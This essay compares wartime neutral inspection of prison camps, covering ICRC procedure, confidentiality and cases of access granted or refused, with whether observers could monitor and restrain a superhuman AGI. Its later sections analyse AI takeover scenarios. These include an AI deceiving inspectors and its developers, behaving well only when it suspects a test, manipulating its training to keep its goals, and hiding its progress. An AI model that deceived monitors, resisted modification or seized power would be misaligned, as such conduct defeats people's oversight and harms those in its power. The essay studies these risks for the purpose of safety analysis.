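# Whether a neutral observer could monitor and restrain a superhuman AGI

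## How neutral observers inspect prison camps

Neutral states and the Red Cross inspect prison camps in wartime, and their visits sometimes restrain captors who could otherwise do as they like. Could any observer do the same if an artificial general intelligence far more capable than people held the power?

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superhuman AGI would be much more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task, including planning and persuasion. Monitoring a captor means finding out reliably what it does, while restraining it means getting it to treat the people in its power better than it otherwise would. An observer can monitor a captor and still fail to restrain it, since the captor may continue as before while being watched.

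Camp inspection follows a treaty and a written procedure, so we can describe fairly exactly what makes it work.

### Protecting Powers and the Red Cross

When a soldier is captured, his government can hardly send its own officials to check on him in the country that holds him, known as the detaining power. Instead, a neutral state called a Protecting Power looks after his government's interests there, including its captured soldiers. The Protecting Power takes orders from neither side. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* (1961), a law-journal article on the growth of the role, quotes the legal scholar Castrén, who says the soldier's government may ask the Protecting Power for a service but cannot demand one.

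The practice is much older than the treaties. In the thirteenth century, the Venetian Resident in Constantinople was responsible for protecting Armenians and Jews there. Visits to prisoners came far later and were informal at first. For example, an American vice consul inspecting a camp that held Japanese prisoners was allowed to taste the meal their captors were serving them. The Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907 codified many of the customary rules on prisoners but left out the Protecting Power.

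In the First World War, armies took more prisoners than in any earlier war and held them for longer, and the public began to care what happened to them. Some belligerents resisted inspection at first, but by the end the warring states were mentioning the Protecting Power in their agreements on prisoners. The agreement that the United States and Germany concluded at Bern on 11 November 1918 refers to the Protecting Power in at least 25 paragraphs.

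Article 86 of the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war then made this practice law. Delegates of the Protecting Power could visit any place, without exception, where a belligerent interned prisoners, and could interview them "as a general rule without witnesses". The phrase "as a general rule" gave a captor who wanted a guard in the room grounds to claim an exception.

The Second World War severely tested the 1929 rules. The Red Cross estimates that about 70% of prisoners of war had no Protecting Power, partly because some captors would not accept one and partly because many prisoners' home states disappeared during the fighting. Where the system worked, it depended on very few neutral countries. In 1945 Switzerland alone represented 34 belligerents, often on opposing sides, so it could remind each captor that the enemy held prisoners too.

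The Red Cross body that visits prison camps is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss-based organisation founded in 1863. It first helped prisoners in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, through parcels and letters. Its delegates began visiting camps in the First World War and made more than 500 visits, by the ICRC's own count. A Protecting Power gets its authority from one or both belligerents and defends their rights and interests of any kind. The ICRC does only humanitarian work, but this can include work that no treaty provides for.

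Both now operate under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which covers the treatment of prisoners of war. Under Article 8, belligerents apply the Convention with the cooperation and "under the scrutiny" of the Protecting Powers. A Protecting Power may use its diplomats and consuls, or appoint delegates from its own citizens or those of other neutral states. The detaining power must approve these delegates, who may not exceed their mission and must take account of its imperative security needs.

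Article 9 allows the ICRC, or any other impartial humanitarian organisation, to do further work for prisoners if the belligerents consent. Under Article 10, if prisoners have no Protecting Power, the detaining power must ask a neutral state or an impartial organisation to take over the role. If that fails, it must request or accept the services of a humanitarian body such as the ICRC, which takes on only the humanitarian duties. France wanted a standing international body ready to step in, and the 1949 conference passed a resolution on the idea. Twelve years later, *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

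The ICRC was the fallback, but it now does almost all of this work, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protecting Powers*, so its way of running a visit is the one to study.

### One visit, step by step

Delegates can inspect a camp only if the captor lets them in. In wars between states, Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention gives delegates of the Protecting Power the right to visit all places where prisoners of war may be. ICRC delegates have the same prerogatives, though the detaining power approves the individual delegates. *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021) adds that the ICRC's right of access is now also customary law, which binds states apart from any treaty. Captors have still refused entry, and in civil wars and internal unrest the ICRC has to negotiate access.

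The organisation also sets terms of its own. In its description of its detention work, the ICRC lists five conditions that it will not bargain over:

- access to all places of detention and to every detainee whom the Geneva Conventions or the access agreement cover;
- access to all the premises in each place that detainees use or that serve them;
- private interviews with detainees whom the delegates select;
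- return visits as often as necessary;
- a complete list of detainees, or permission to draw one up.

Article 126 has no equivalent to the list of names. The list lets the delegates check at any later date whether a particular person is still there.

Article 126 gives delegates "full liberty" to choose where they go, whether to camps, labour sites or the stations prisoners pass through during transfers. On arrival they meet the officials in charge, explain the purpose of their visit, and collect figures, lists and plans of the buildings. The officials describe how the place runs and what has changed since the last visit. Staff then show the delegates all of it, including the kitchens, the sick bay, the punishment cells and the interrogation rooms. A doctor, an engineer or a nutritionist may come along. Delegates insist on seeing every room to be sure that nobody is hiding prisoners from them,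 as Aeschlimann (2005) explained in *Protection of detainees* when he headed the ICRC division responsible for this work.

The interviews take up most of the visit. The 1949 text is stricter about them than the old one, because its drafters dropped "as a general rule" after events that included a staged camp fooling an ICRC visitor in 1944. Delegates choose which detainees to interview and where, which may be in a cell, the library or the exercise yard, and within reason they set no time limit. They bring their own interpreter if they can. An interview in one prison may reveal what happened earlier in a police station or an interrogation centre that the delegates have never entered. They treat each account as subjective and compare it with other sources and with what they saw on the tour. The ICRC's *Respect for the life and dignity of the detainees* adds that delegates tell the authorities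 nothing a detainee has told them without that detainee's express consent.

Before leaving, the delegates meet again with the commandant or whoever is in charge. They present their findings, propose changes and note the response. The commandant has the authority to resolve some problems at this stage. Article 126 does not provide for this meeting. Treaty law lets the delegates enter the camp and interview prisoners without guards present, but ICRC practice largely determines what happens to the findings afterwards.

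The ICRC submits its findings and recommendations to the detaining authorities in confidential reports. Aeschlimann describes a series of approaches, starting with the prison's management and moving up the civilian, military or police chain of command. The ICRC first submits working papers, then summary reports on one or more prisons or on a single problem. A Protecting Power, by contrast, acts for the prisoners' home state. Quentin-Baxter, New Zealand's representative at the 1949 conference, counted sending "reports to the outside world" among its functions.

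The delegates then make repeat visits, in practice at intervals ranging from a day to a year or more. Under Article 126 the captor may not restrict the length or frequency of visits, and may prohibit them only for "imperative military necessity", as an exceptional and temporary measure. The 1929 article had no such exception, so the newer text is not stricter in every respect. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* doubts that a captor could honestly invoke the exception outside rare cases, such as at a forward collecting point in the middle of an attack.

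A single visit has few lasting effects, in Aeschlimann's experience, and it can leave prisoners who talked to the delegates worse off, because the captor may punish them afterwards. The prospect of a second interview with the same prisoner gives the captor a reason not to. Once the ICRC has registered a detainee, it asks after that person at each later visit and follows any transfer, which makes it harder for someone to vanish unnoticed.

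In 2004 the ICRC visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places of detention across more than 80 countries. Most of them were not prisoners of war, and about three-quarters of the settings it was then visiting were not armed conflicts. By then the ICRC had made the 1949 treaty's procedure for prisoners of war its standard everywhere.

### Why the findings stay confidential

The ICRC keeps its inspectors' findings confidential mainly to gain access to prisoners, though silence about torture can look like complicity. Captors will admit a discreet visitor where they would refuse a journalist, and they will discuss torture with someone who won't quote them. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* argues that confidential talks also let the organisation take up abuses while they are still going on, and that they protect its staff and the people it is trying to help.

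The ICRC also stays out of all legal proceedings to protect its neutrality. If prosecutors could use its reports in court, every captor would have reason to see its delegates as gathering evidence for the other side. The International Criminal Court and several other international tribunals have accepted its right to withhold confidential information, a privilege the ICRC says no other organisation holds.

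By keeping its findings confidential, the ICRC usually gives up the pressure that publicity might bring, and its delegates do not testify against people whose crimes they may have documented. It also risks making the captor look good. Aeschlimann says authorities agree to visits partly because they often bring a favourable image, and he concedes that the ICRC has to be wary of captors who exploit its presence. A government can publicise the visits while the ICRC stays silent about what it found. In favour of confidentiality, he cites the wishes of the detainees, who generally care less about publicity for their situation than about not being abandoned.

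The ICRC's confidentiality has limits, and a captor knows roughly what they are. The ICRC may denounce violations publicly when four conditions are all met: the violations are major and repeated, or likely to be repeated; its staff have witnessed them or reliable sources have established their extent; confidential efforts have failed to stop them; and publicity would serve the people affected. It may also take milder steps, either suspending its visits or sharing its concerns privately with governments that have influence over the captor. The captor must keep the ICRC's reports confidential too, and if it does not, the ICRC may consider itself free to speak publicly.

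In May 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* published a leaked report of the kind the rule normally keeps confidential. The ICRC had given the report to the American authorities, and it detailed the findings from visits to detainees in Iraq between May and November 2003. The public learned of these findings about six months after the last visit. The ICRC was unhappy about the leak because it worried about the effect on the detainees and feared that other governments would conclude it had changed its working methods.

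It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the bargain works. The claim that confidentiality saves lives comes from the organisation that practises it, and most of the successes that would support the claim are confidential.

### From access to response

Neutral inspection of prison camps depends on five things: access, observation, report, audience and response. An observer gets in, finds out what the captor is doing, and reports it to people whose reaction the captor has reason to care about. The captor then changes its conduct. Access and observation are enough for monitoring. Restraint normally needs all five, and if any one is missing, the prisoners are little better off than before.

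Most of the procedure serves the early links. The free choice of places, the tour of every room, the private interviews and the list of names all make it harder for a captor to control what the delegates learn. The later links depend much more on who receives the findings. Under the confidentiality rule, the first audience is the captor's own hierarchy. The theory is that a minister or a general may dislike what a camp commandant is doing, or at least dislike having to answer for it. Friendly governments come next, and the public last. A captor who expects the findings to travel that far may improve conditions before anyone writes a report. Aeschlimann thinks that visits can to some extent prevent abuse "by simply taking place". This is a senior practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the chain, because the captor is reacting to an audience it expects.

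Only the captor can decide how to respond to what observers find. When the trouble is poverty or disorder, the ICRC can help directly with food, medicine, water systems or training for the guards. When the abuse is policy, it can only try to persuade the captor to stop. Aeschlimann writes that persuasion works if there is a minimum of political will, which outside governments or public pressure may have to create. Quentin-Baxter told the 1949 conference that an observer has no power to command. He added that the Protecting Power's presence and its ability to see what was happening were the only preventive measure available against an unscrupulous belligerent.

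## The argument that inspection would fail, and who plays the captor

If an AGI had motives like ours, it might treat people the way humans have treated others who could not resist them. Humans have worked captives to death and keep billions of animals on factory farms, but they have also fed captured enemy soldiers and sent them home after the war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AGIs to a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He concedes that the argument is far from conclusive, since a stronger species might turn out to be kind.

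One way to guess how an AGI would behave is to ask what has restrained human captors and whether it would also restrain an AGI. If it was conscience, an AGI with a similar conscience might behave as well as the better captors did, but if it was fear of the consequences, the AGI would need something to fear. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, raises the worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human honesty and helpfulness may rest on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence. Camp inspection is a useful test case because it leads some captors to behave better even though the inspector has no power over them.

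### Five premises

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. An inspector can get in only if the captor consents.
2. Once inside, the inspector must be able to see through whatever the captor has arranged for the visit.
3. The inspector must be neutral between the captor and the captives.
4. The findings must reach an audience whose reaction the captor has reason to heed.
5. A superhuman AGI with people in its power would satisfy none of these conditions. It could refuse entry, it could fool any inspector it did admit, no human would be neutral, and it could ignore whoever objected.

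Therefore, no observer could restrain such an AGI.

The first four premises come from the prison camps. Because a Swiss delegate is neutral, a captor who would arrest an enemy officer will let the delegate in, and outsiders will believe the delegate's account more readily than the enemy's.

The fifth premise contains four separate claims about AGI, and the sceptic needs only one of them to be true. For example, an AGI that welcomed inspectors and cared about its reputation could still deceive every inspector. Anyone who thinks inspection could work therefore has to answer all four claims rather than just one.

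However, the premises are more absolute than the history of the camps supports. Wartime inspection has been partial and unreliable, but it has still helped some prisoners. The sceptic has to show that an AGI would fall so far short of the conditions inspection depends on that even partial inspection would not help.

The argument is also limited to whether inspection and reporting would make a difference. Even if inspection failed completely, an AGI might treat people well because it wanted to, or people might keep the ability to switch it off.

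### The company as captor, or the AGI as captor

When people compare AI oversight to prison inspection, they can have either of two captors in mind.

In one version, an outside assessor inspects the AI company. The company owns the computers and holds the AI, and its managers decide whom to let in. The assessor asks for access, examines the AI and the company's precautions, and reports on them, roughly as third-party auditors of AI companies do today. The managers are humans about as capable as the assessor, and they can lose customers, lose lawsuits and, in some cases, go to prison.

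In this version, an assessor visits an AI company mostly to protect people outside it, whom its AI might harm, whereas ICRC delegates visit a prison camp to protect the people held there. But Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AIs to cooperate with people, suggests that future AIs may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If so, the AI would be a prisoner in a fairly ordinary sense and would also be owed visits for its own sake.

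In the other version, the AGI is the captor and humanity is the captive. No manager could dismiss or overrule the AGI. The inspectors would have to come from the captives or from other AIs, because there is no neutral country like Switzerland outside the conflict to send them.

The sceptical argument is about an AGI captor, so evidence about companies does not easily apply to it. If a company corrects a fault after an audit, we learn that its managers care about regulators, customers or the public, but we learn very little about an AGI that depends on none of these. Conversely, even a proof that nobody could inspect an all-powerful AGI would give a company no excuse for turning auditors away now.

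The two versions can also overlap. Suppose a company believes it controls its AI, but the AI has learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test. The managers may answer the assessor's questions honestly but incorrectly, because the AI has deceived them too. The assessor would then be like delegates interviewing the commandant while one of the prisoners secretly ran the camp. In a February 2025 essay on when to worry about AI systems seeking power, Carlsmith describes a mild form of this, in which an AI could manipulate its own training to keep its goals from being changed but could not yet escape or take over anything.

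### Three stages of power

Who plays the captor depends on who holds power, which could change over time. At the first stage, the developers hold it. They can retrain the AI, restrict what it does or shut it down, and if it tried to break free, it would almost certainly fail.

At the second stage, power is contested, and an attempt by the AI to take control might succeed or fail. This is an example of what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in charge only because the AIs choose not to seek power, because people actively and successfully limit the AIs' options, or through some combination of the two. He thinks the default path to superintelligent AI leads to such a condition.

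At the third stage the AGI holds the power, meaning it could almost certainly take control, even if it hasn't done so yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Several AIs that could easily coordinate might be in the same position together.

The sceptic's four conditions look different at each stage:

| | Developers hold the power | Power is contested | The AGI holds the power |
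|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent the inspector needs | The company's, unless the law compels it | The company's for AIs it still controls, the AI's own for any that have escaped | The AGI's |
| Who might deceive the inspector | The company's staff, and perhaps the AI | Mainly the AI | The AGI |
| Who could be neutral | People with no stake in the company | Very few people, since every human has a stake in the outcome | Perhaps no human |
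| Who could react to the findings | Regulators, courts, customers | Anyone who can still cut off the AI's computers, money or allies | No obvious audience |

The stages describe an AGI's power, while "superhuman" describes its capability, and it might not gain both at once. For a time, developers might keep a superhuman AGI on computers they completely control. The second premise would then be a serious problem for an inspector, because the AGI could probably deceive him. The first and fourth premises would be much less of a problem, because the developers could still let him in and shut the AGI down.

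People disagree about how long such a gap could last. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligent AI a decisive advantage. He doesn't think this is obvious, though, because that AI would arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker ones. Some would be guarding it, and others would belong to competing companies. His optimism depends heavily on these other AIs, and he admits that they could go rogue too, together or separately.

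The sceptical argument hardly applies at the first stage and is strongest at the third. Most of the debate worth having is about the second, contested stage. The longer someone expects that stage to last, the more reason they have to train inspectors, who would be of little use in an afternoon but could be well worth having over ten years.

### When a captor holds back

A simple condition for when a captor will hold back helps to show why monitoring does not always bring restraint. The one below is a simplification made up for this comparison, and nobody has tested it on real captors. A captor holds back from mistreating its captives when

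v + p × L ≥ g

where g is what the captor would gain from the mistreatment, v is its own aversion to it, p is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss that audiences would then impose. All the quantities except p are in the same arbitrary units.

Suppose a captor has g = 10, v = 2 and L = 20. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the left side is 2 + 10 = 12, which is more than 10, so the captor holds back. If the chance is only 0.2, the left side is 2 + 4 = 6, and the mistreatment goes ahead. The two sides are equal at p = 0.4. An inspector who raises the chance of exposure from 0.2 to just above 0.4 therefore prevents the mistreatment, even though most of it would still have gone undiscovered.

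If L is zero, the left side is 2 for any p, so even certain exposure changes nothing. A small L can be almost as ineffective. With L = 5 and p = 1, the left side is 7, and the captor continues despite certain exposure.

Monitoring affects p, but restraint requires the whole inequality to hold, and L depends on people other than the inspector. If v is 10 or more, the captor behaves well even when nobody is watching, and an inspector can only confirm that good behavior.

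Restraint depends on the captor's own estimate of p. Delegates may therefore restrain a commandant they cannot monitor, if he wrongly believes they will find out what he does. But a superhuman AGI would probably estimate its chance of exposure far more accurately than a commandant could, so inspectors could not count on bluffing it.

The condition leaves out a lot. Delegates sometimes persuade a captor to change its mind, which raises v, and some suffering in camps comes from poverty or disorder and doesn't benefit the captor. A captor may also enjoy cruelty, in which case v is negative and the audience must apply more pressure.

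Carlsmith offers a fuller framework for a related choice, an AI's decision about whether to seize power. It depends on how satisfied the AI is with behaving well, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how much it fears failing. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if it means a life on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

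Her scruples correspond to v and her fear of getting caught to p × L. Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's motives "motivation control" and shaping its options "option control". He points out that societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Inspection is mainly option control, because it makes mistreatment riskier for a captor without changing the captor's motives.

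His framework also implies that, at the third stage, an AI that can take over very easily and by many routes needn't worry about failing. Its scruples also restrain it less, because it can probably find a route they don't forbid. The same could happen to v. A captor that would never beat a prisoner might still let prisoners go hungry, and an inventive AGI could find forms of mistreatment that its aversion doesn't cover.

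People may be able to build up L deliberately during the contested stage. Forethought observes that a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend, has "little to lose" by rebelling, since people would modify it or shut it down if it pursued those goals openly. Forethought proposes paying such AIs, so that a failed rebellion would cost them their future income. But if an AI values each extra dollar as much as the last and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would deter it. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, so that extra resources matter less to them the more they have.

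In its worked example, the AI's utility from wealth w in dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so its expected utility is about 0.50. The AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay if it cooperates. Cooperation is better when 0.51 times the utility of the payment exceeds 0.50, which requires a payment of about $394. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day.

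The sum is tiny because the example assumes an AI that gets almost all its possible utility from a few hundred dollars, and nobody yet knows how reliably training can produce such an AI. A deal of some size is possible whenever the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. This can be true even of a very powerful AI, which may suspect that an apparent chance to escape is a test or that someone is watching. But Forethought accepts that the condition fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. The payments it proposes could help inspectors at the contested stage, but by the third stage the AGI could take what people were offering.

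Even a very strong AGI might lose something by seizing power. In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that taking over the world by violence brings losses to whoever does it, and gives this as a reason for worrying less than others do. If he is right, L is above zero while other parties can still resist, and an observer who warned them in time could matter a great deal. The prospect of these losses does much less to protect people whom the AGI already rules, because it has already taken the losses by then.

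## When the captor must agree to be inspected

A captor consents to an inspection when it could keep the inspector out but lets him in, even reluctantly. A government that opens its camps because it fears a scandal has consented in this sense. A prison governor whose minister orders him to open the doors has not, because he had no power to keep them shut.

Some captors consent to inspection one visit at a time, and may refuse a visit even if they allowed the last one. The ICRC has to work this way in civil wars. States that sign the Third Geneva Convention consent before they hold any prisoners, so a later refusal breaks a promise. This gives them more reason to allow visits, but ICRC delegates still can't force their way in.

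An inspector doesn't need the captor's consent when someone else can force the captor to grant access. For example, a court may send inspectors into a local jail, and the jailer must admit them as long as the police will enforce the order. The inspectors then depend on the court and the police instead of the jailer.

### Captors who agreed and captors who refused

Early in the First World War, Germany restricted neutral visits to its prison camps but had loosened the restrictions by 1916. The United States was still neutral and looked after British prisoners there. Its ambassador, James Gerard, writes in his memoir *My Four Years in Germany* (1917) that he got no answer to his proposals until he threatened to sit on a chair outside the chancellor's palace. German officials then settled the terms with him in twenty minutes. His staff could visit camps on a day's notice where possible, and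 could talk to prisoners within sight of the camp officials but out of their hearing. In return, American diplomats in Britain got the same rights to visit German prisoners.

Bolivia and Paraguay both admitted ICRC delegates to their prisoner-of-war camps during the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, although the 1929 Convention bound neither of them. Captors may therefore agree to inspection without a treaty. The two governments probably agreed partly because each held soldiers from the other side. But Paraguay held far more prisoners than Bolivia did, so it had less to gain from reciprocal treatment.

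In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, North Korea largely ignored the ICRC, while the other side admitted it. The 1949 Conventions were not yet in force, but both sides had declared that they would follow their humanitarian principles. The ICRC sent 200 messages to the North Korean government between June 1950 and December 1951 and received replies to two, according to Wylie and Crossland's *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956*. The ICRC's president travelled to Peking in the spring of 1951, but the Chinese Red Cross would not press his case. North Korea did accept visitors it could choose. Communist "peace movements" and their Western sympathisers had free access to the northern camps and reported on what they saw.

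The United Nations command, which held the communist prisoners, let ICRC delegates in even though it complained that it alone had to apply the rules. Refusing would have damaged its international standing and strengthened the allegations that it was using germ warfare. It would also have ended any hope of getting aid to its own men in the North.

However, the command tried to narrow what it had agreed to. In August 1950 General MacArthur announced that all four Geneva Conventions would guide his forces, including the one on civilians. After South Korean troops treated civilians appallingly, he quietly limited his responsibility to the Convention on prisoners of war. By mid-1951 the command was refusing to recognise the ICRC's role under all four, "because of what its delegates might discover and report". The command also tried to change the delegates' status from "accredited" to "invited",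 and insisted on commenting on their camp reports before they went to UN headquarters in New York.

Russia has refused the ICRC access to prisoners in its war with Ukraine, although the Third Geneva Convention binds both countries. The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026) reports that the ICRC had visited thousands of prisoners on both sides, but has not reached any held in Russia since 2024. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, met senior Russian officials on 1 and 2 July 2026, and ICRC's *Russia* (2026) lists access to prisoners of war among the subjects discussed. In September the ICRC confirmed that it still had no access. Cyprus Mail's *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026) notes that UN investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention centres. Russia denies mistreating prisoners.

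In late October, Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners counted about 1,500 captives who faced prosecution in Russia but whom Russia had never confirmed holding as prisoners of war, according to Stanovych (2026), in *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024*. A captive's wife told Stanovych that whenever families locate a relative, Russia moves him to another prison. Repeat visits and a list of names are meant to prevent this. The two governments still trade prisoners, so Russia can evidently get its soldiers back without letting inspectors into its prisons. On 11 November they agreed in principle to a large exchange, which KIOS's *Russia and Ukraine agree to a prisoner exchange* (2026) describes as the main result of two days of American-mediated talks.

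In the Gaza conflict, both sides refused the ICRC access to people they held. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad kept their Israeli hostages from all contact with the outside world. A visit might have revealed where the hostages were hidden. Israel had allowed the ICRC to visit Palestinian security prisoners since 1967 and wrote the practice into its prison service's rules in 2002, but it stopped the visits after the attack of 7 October 2023. *Justice Delayed, Justice Denied?* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) notes that Israel never clearly explained why. Officials seem to have worried about prison security and to have objected to outside monitoring while the hostages got no visits.

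Four Israeli organisations challenged the ban on Red Cross visits in February 2024, and the government asked for about 30 postponements. In May 2026, with a ruling approaching, the prime minister offered visits to five facilities, without private interviews. On 3 June the Supreme Court ruled the whole ban unlawful. By then no hostage, living or dead, remained in Gaza. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez wrote that international obligations "stand regardless of reciprocity" (The Times of Israel, *High Court annuls government ban on Red Cross visits*).

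The ruling did not reopen the prisons. Sharon reports in *High Court gives government 2 weeks to specify terms* that a month later the prison service issued a temporary order letting the ICRC see just 20 prisoners a year at each facility. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which had led the original petition, asked the court to hold the government in contempt. It argued that with so few interviews, prison staff could easily work out who had complained. The government replied that the new rules met new security requirements.

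On 9 September ICRC delegates toured part of an Israeli military detention facility but met no detainees. In late October the organisation confirmed that it had received a list of detainees' names, the first complete information on detainees from Gaza since the war began (Yohanan, *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list*). Visits had still not resumed on 2 November (Libnanews, *Palestinian prisoners*). The court has declined to intervene in the new restrictions and has closed the contempt case (IsraelInfo, *БАГАЦ отказался отменять жесткие ограничения ШАБАС на визиты Красного Креста*).

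Israel's Supreme Court had formal authority over access to the country's prisons, but people who answered to the government controlled who actually got in. Five months after the court's judgment, no delegate had interviewed a prisoner.

### What the captors gained by agreeing

The most obvious benefit of inspection to a captor is protection for its own people held by the enemy. Germany got visits to its prisoners in Britain, and the UN command hoped to get parcels and medicine into North Korea. But this benefit can't fully explain why captors agree to inspection, because the UN command kept admitting delegates after it was plain that the North would give nothing back. Wylie and Crossland conclude that reciprocity has had little effect on how belligerents have behaved since then.

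A captor may also want a credible witness. The UN command faced accusations that it could not settle by denying them, and Barak-Erez argued that ICRC visits could help Israel answer claims of mistreatment. Because the captor needs a visitor whom outsiders trust, the visitor has some power to insist on proper terms.

Delegates could also be useful to the captor. The UN command had little experience running prison camps and came to value the ICRC's expertise. It sometimes asked the delegates for help with matters that were not strictly humanitarian.

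Historians have partly inferred these motives, since governments seldom say they admit inspectors to look good. But the captors who agreed nearly always had something to gain. Those who refused either expected little in return or thought they could get the same benefits another way. For example, North Korea had friendly visitors to praise its camps, and Russia can negotiate prisoner exchanges.

### Who controls the door to an AGI

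While developers hold the hardware, an inspector needs the company's permission, or a law that overrides the company, but not the AI's permission. The developers can give him far more access than any camp commandant has ever offered a delegate, by copying the AI, opening its internal workings to him, and letting him ask it the same question a thousand times.

The sceptic's first premise is therefore wrong about an AGI at this stage, if it means that the AGI must consent. But inspectors may still need the company's consent. If the company grants access one visit at a time, it can withdraw that access when the findings become embarrassing, much as the UN command tried to do. A legal duty to admit inspectors would help if the state could enforce it. The Israeli case gives some reason for caution, although a government can send police into a company more easily than a court can force a government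 to act.

Once an AGI holds the power, it decides on every visit afresh, whatever anyone has signed.

Most of the reasons that led human captors to accept inspection would be weak or absent for such an AGI. People would have no prisoners to trade, and nothing else to offer unless they still controlled copies or resources that the AGI valued. It would be unlikely to need their advice on running a camp. It might care about its reputation if anyone's opinion could affect it or mattered to it.

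On the other hand, admitting inspectors might pose almost no risk to the AGI. A human captor refuses partly because a delegate may find something and someone may act on it. An AGI confident that it could deceive or ignore the delegate would have little to fear. Although the sceptic is right that it could refuse entry, it might let people in as freely as North Korea let in the peace movements, and with as little benefit to the captives. The inspector could then infer very little from being admitted about how the AGI behaved.

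### The commitment problem

People might try to bargain for access before the AGI becomes powerful. An AI that still depended on its developers might promise to admit inspectors forever in exchange for more freedom or resources now. But it would have to keep that promise after it had become powerful and no longer depended on them.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this difficulty between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational governments sometimes fail to reach one partly because a state may be unable to commit to keeping it. If the state's power is growing, it will later be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to the earlier bargain. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still has the advantage. This can happen even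 if neither side is wrong about the other's strength or intentions.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people and an AI divide a resource worth 100 in each of two periods. Either side can start a fight. Both sides lose 10 by fighting, and the winner takes the whole resource from then on. People have a 90% chance of winning in the first period but a 10% chance in the second.

If people fight at once, they can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170, while the AI can expect 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10. Both would do better under a deal that gave people 175 and the AI 25. But people can receive at most 100 in the first period, so the AI would have to hand over another 75 in the second. By then the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so it would leave people no more than 20. People who foresee this expect at most 120 from keeping the peace, which is less than the 170 they expect from fighting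 at once, so they fight, which here means switching the AI off.

A right to inspect the AGI later has the same problem as the 75 units. Even if the AGI offers it sincerely and people badly want it, they can't enforce it if the AGI changes its mind.

An honest inspector can't solve this problem by giving people better information. A report that the AI is about to become much stronger would not make its promise more believable, and it would give people a reason to act at once. An AI that expected this reaction would have a reason to hide its progress from the inspector. But his warning could be very valuable to people who would otherwise miss their last chance to act.

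Slower change leaves more room for peaceful bargains. If people's chance of winning in the example fell only to 70%, the AI could expect 20 from a fight in the second period. People could then keep up to 80, for a total of 180, which is better than the 170 they would get by fighting. But a series of small shifts could still end with the AGI in full control, because people might give up a little access each year if no single loss was worth a fight.

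Developers can also try to train an AI to value keeping its word, which a government can't do with a rival state. If the training worked, the AGI might keep the bargain even when it no longer had to. But people would need good evidence that it had worked, because an AI that planned to break the bargain would make the same promise.

People currently face the commitment problem too, because they are the stronger party and an AI that cooperates in return for future payment has to trust them to pay. Forethought's proposal to pay AIs depends on AIs believing that people will keep their word.

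### What would have to survive the shift

One reply to the sceptic is that people could establish the inspectors' rights while developers still hold the power. Delegates at the 1949 Geneva conference had a similar idea, prompted by Germany's conduct in the recent war. Germany had accepted the 1929 Convention, but after conquering Poland it rejected Sweden's efforts to protect Polish prisoners, arguing that Poland no longer existed as a state. It treated France a little better. After the 1940 armistice, it let George Scapini, a minister in the defeated Vichy government, represent the 1.8 million French prisoners in Germany, but he had less authority than the Convention required and served a government that Germany could coerce.

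The 1949 Convention's drafters recognised that a bargain struck after a defeat gives the loser little protection, so they tried to fix the terms beforehand. Article 10 forbids states to use a special agreement to replace proper protection when military events have restricted one side's freedom to negotiate. This has worked poorly, and Wylie and Crossland count only three occasions, apart from the Suez crisis of 1956, on which states have met their obligation to accredit Protecting Powers.

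A written right to inspect would restrain an all-powerful AGI even less than the Geneva Conventions restrained the states that broke them, because those states still had to worry about other states. Inspectors would need some other check on the AGI that still worked after it gained power.

People might get the AGI to accept inspectors by controlling the electricity its computers need, or some other resource it couldn't replace, and cutting off the supply if it turned them away. This might work for as long as people could really cut off the supply. But an AGI that people could still shut down this way would not be fully in control, so the arrangement would prolong the stage in which control is contested. That would be a great achievement, and it is probably the best argument for settling inspectors' access rights early, but it would not show that those rights could outlast the AGI's victory.

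Other AIs could enforce the agreement instead. They would have to stay strong enough to hurt the AGI and independent enough to be willing to. Carlsmith's worry that AIs might go rogue together applies to them as much as to any other guards.

People would also have to be able to use the right to inspect. In 1949 France proposed a standing committee of thirty eminent people, meant partly for a future war that left no neutral states. The conference rejected the idea because delegates doubted that such a committee could operate in those conditions. Human inspectors living under an AGI would have the same problem. They would need somewhere to work, a way to communicate, and enough independence to publish a finding the AGI disliked, and the AGI could take any of these away.

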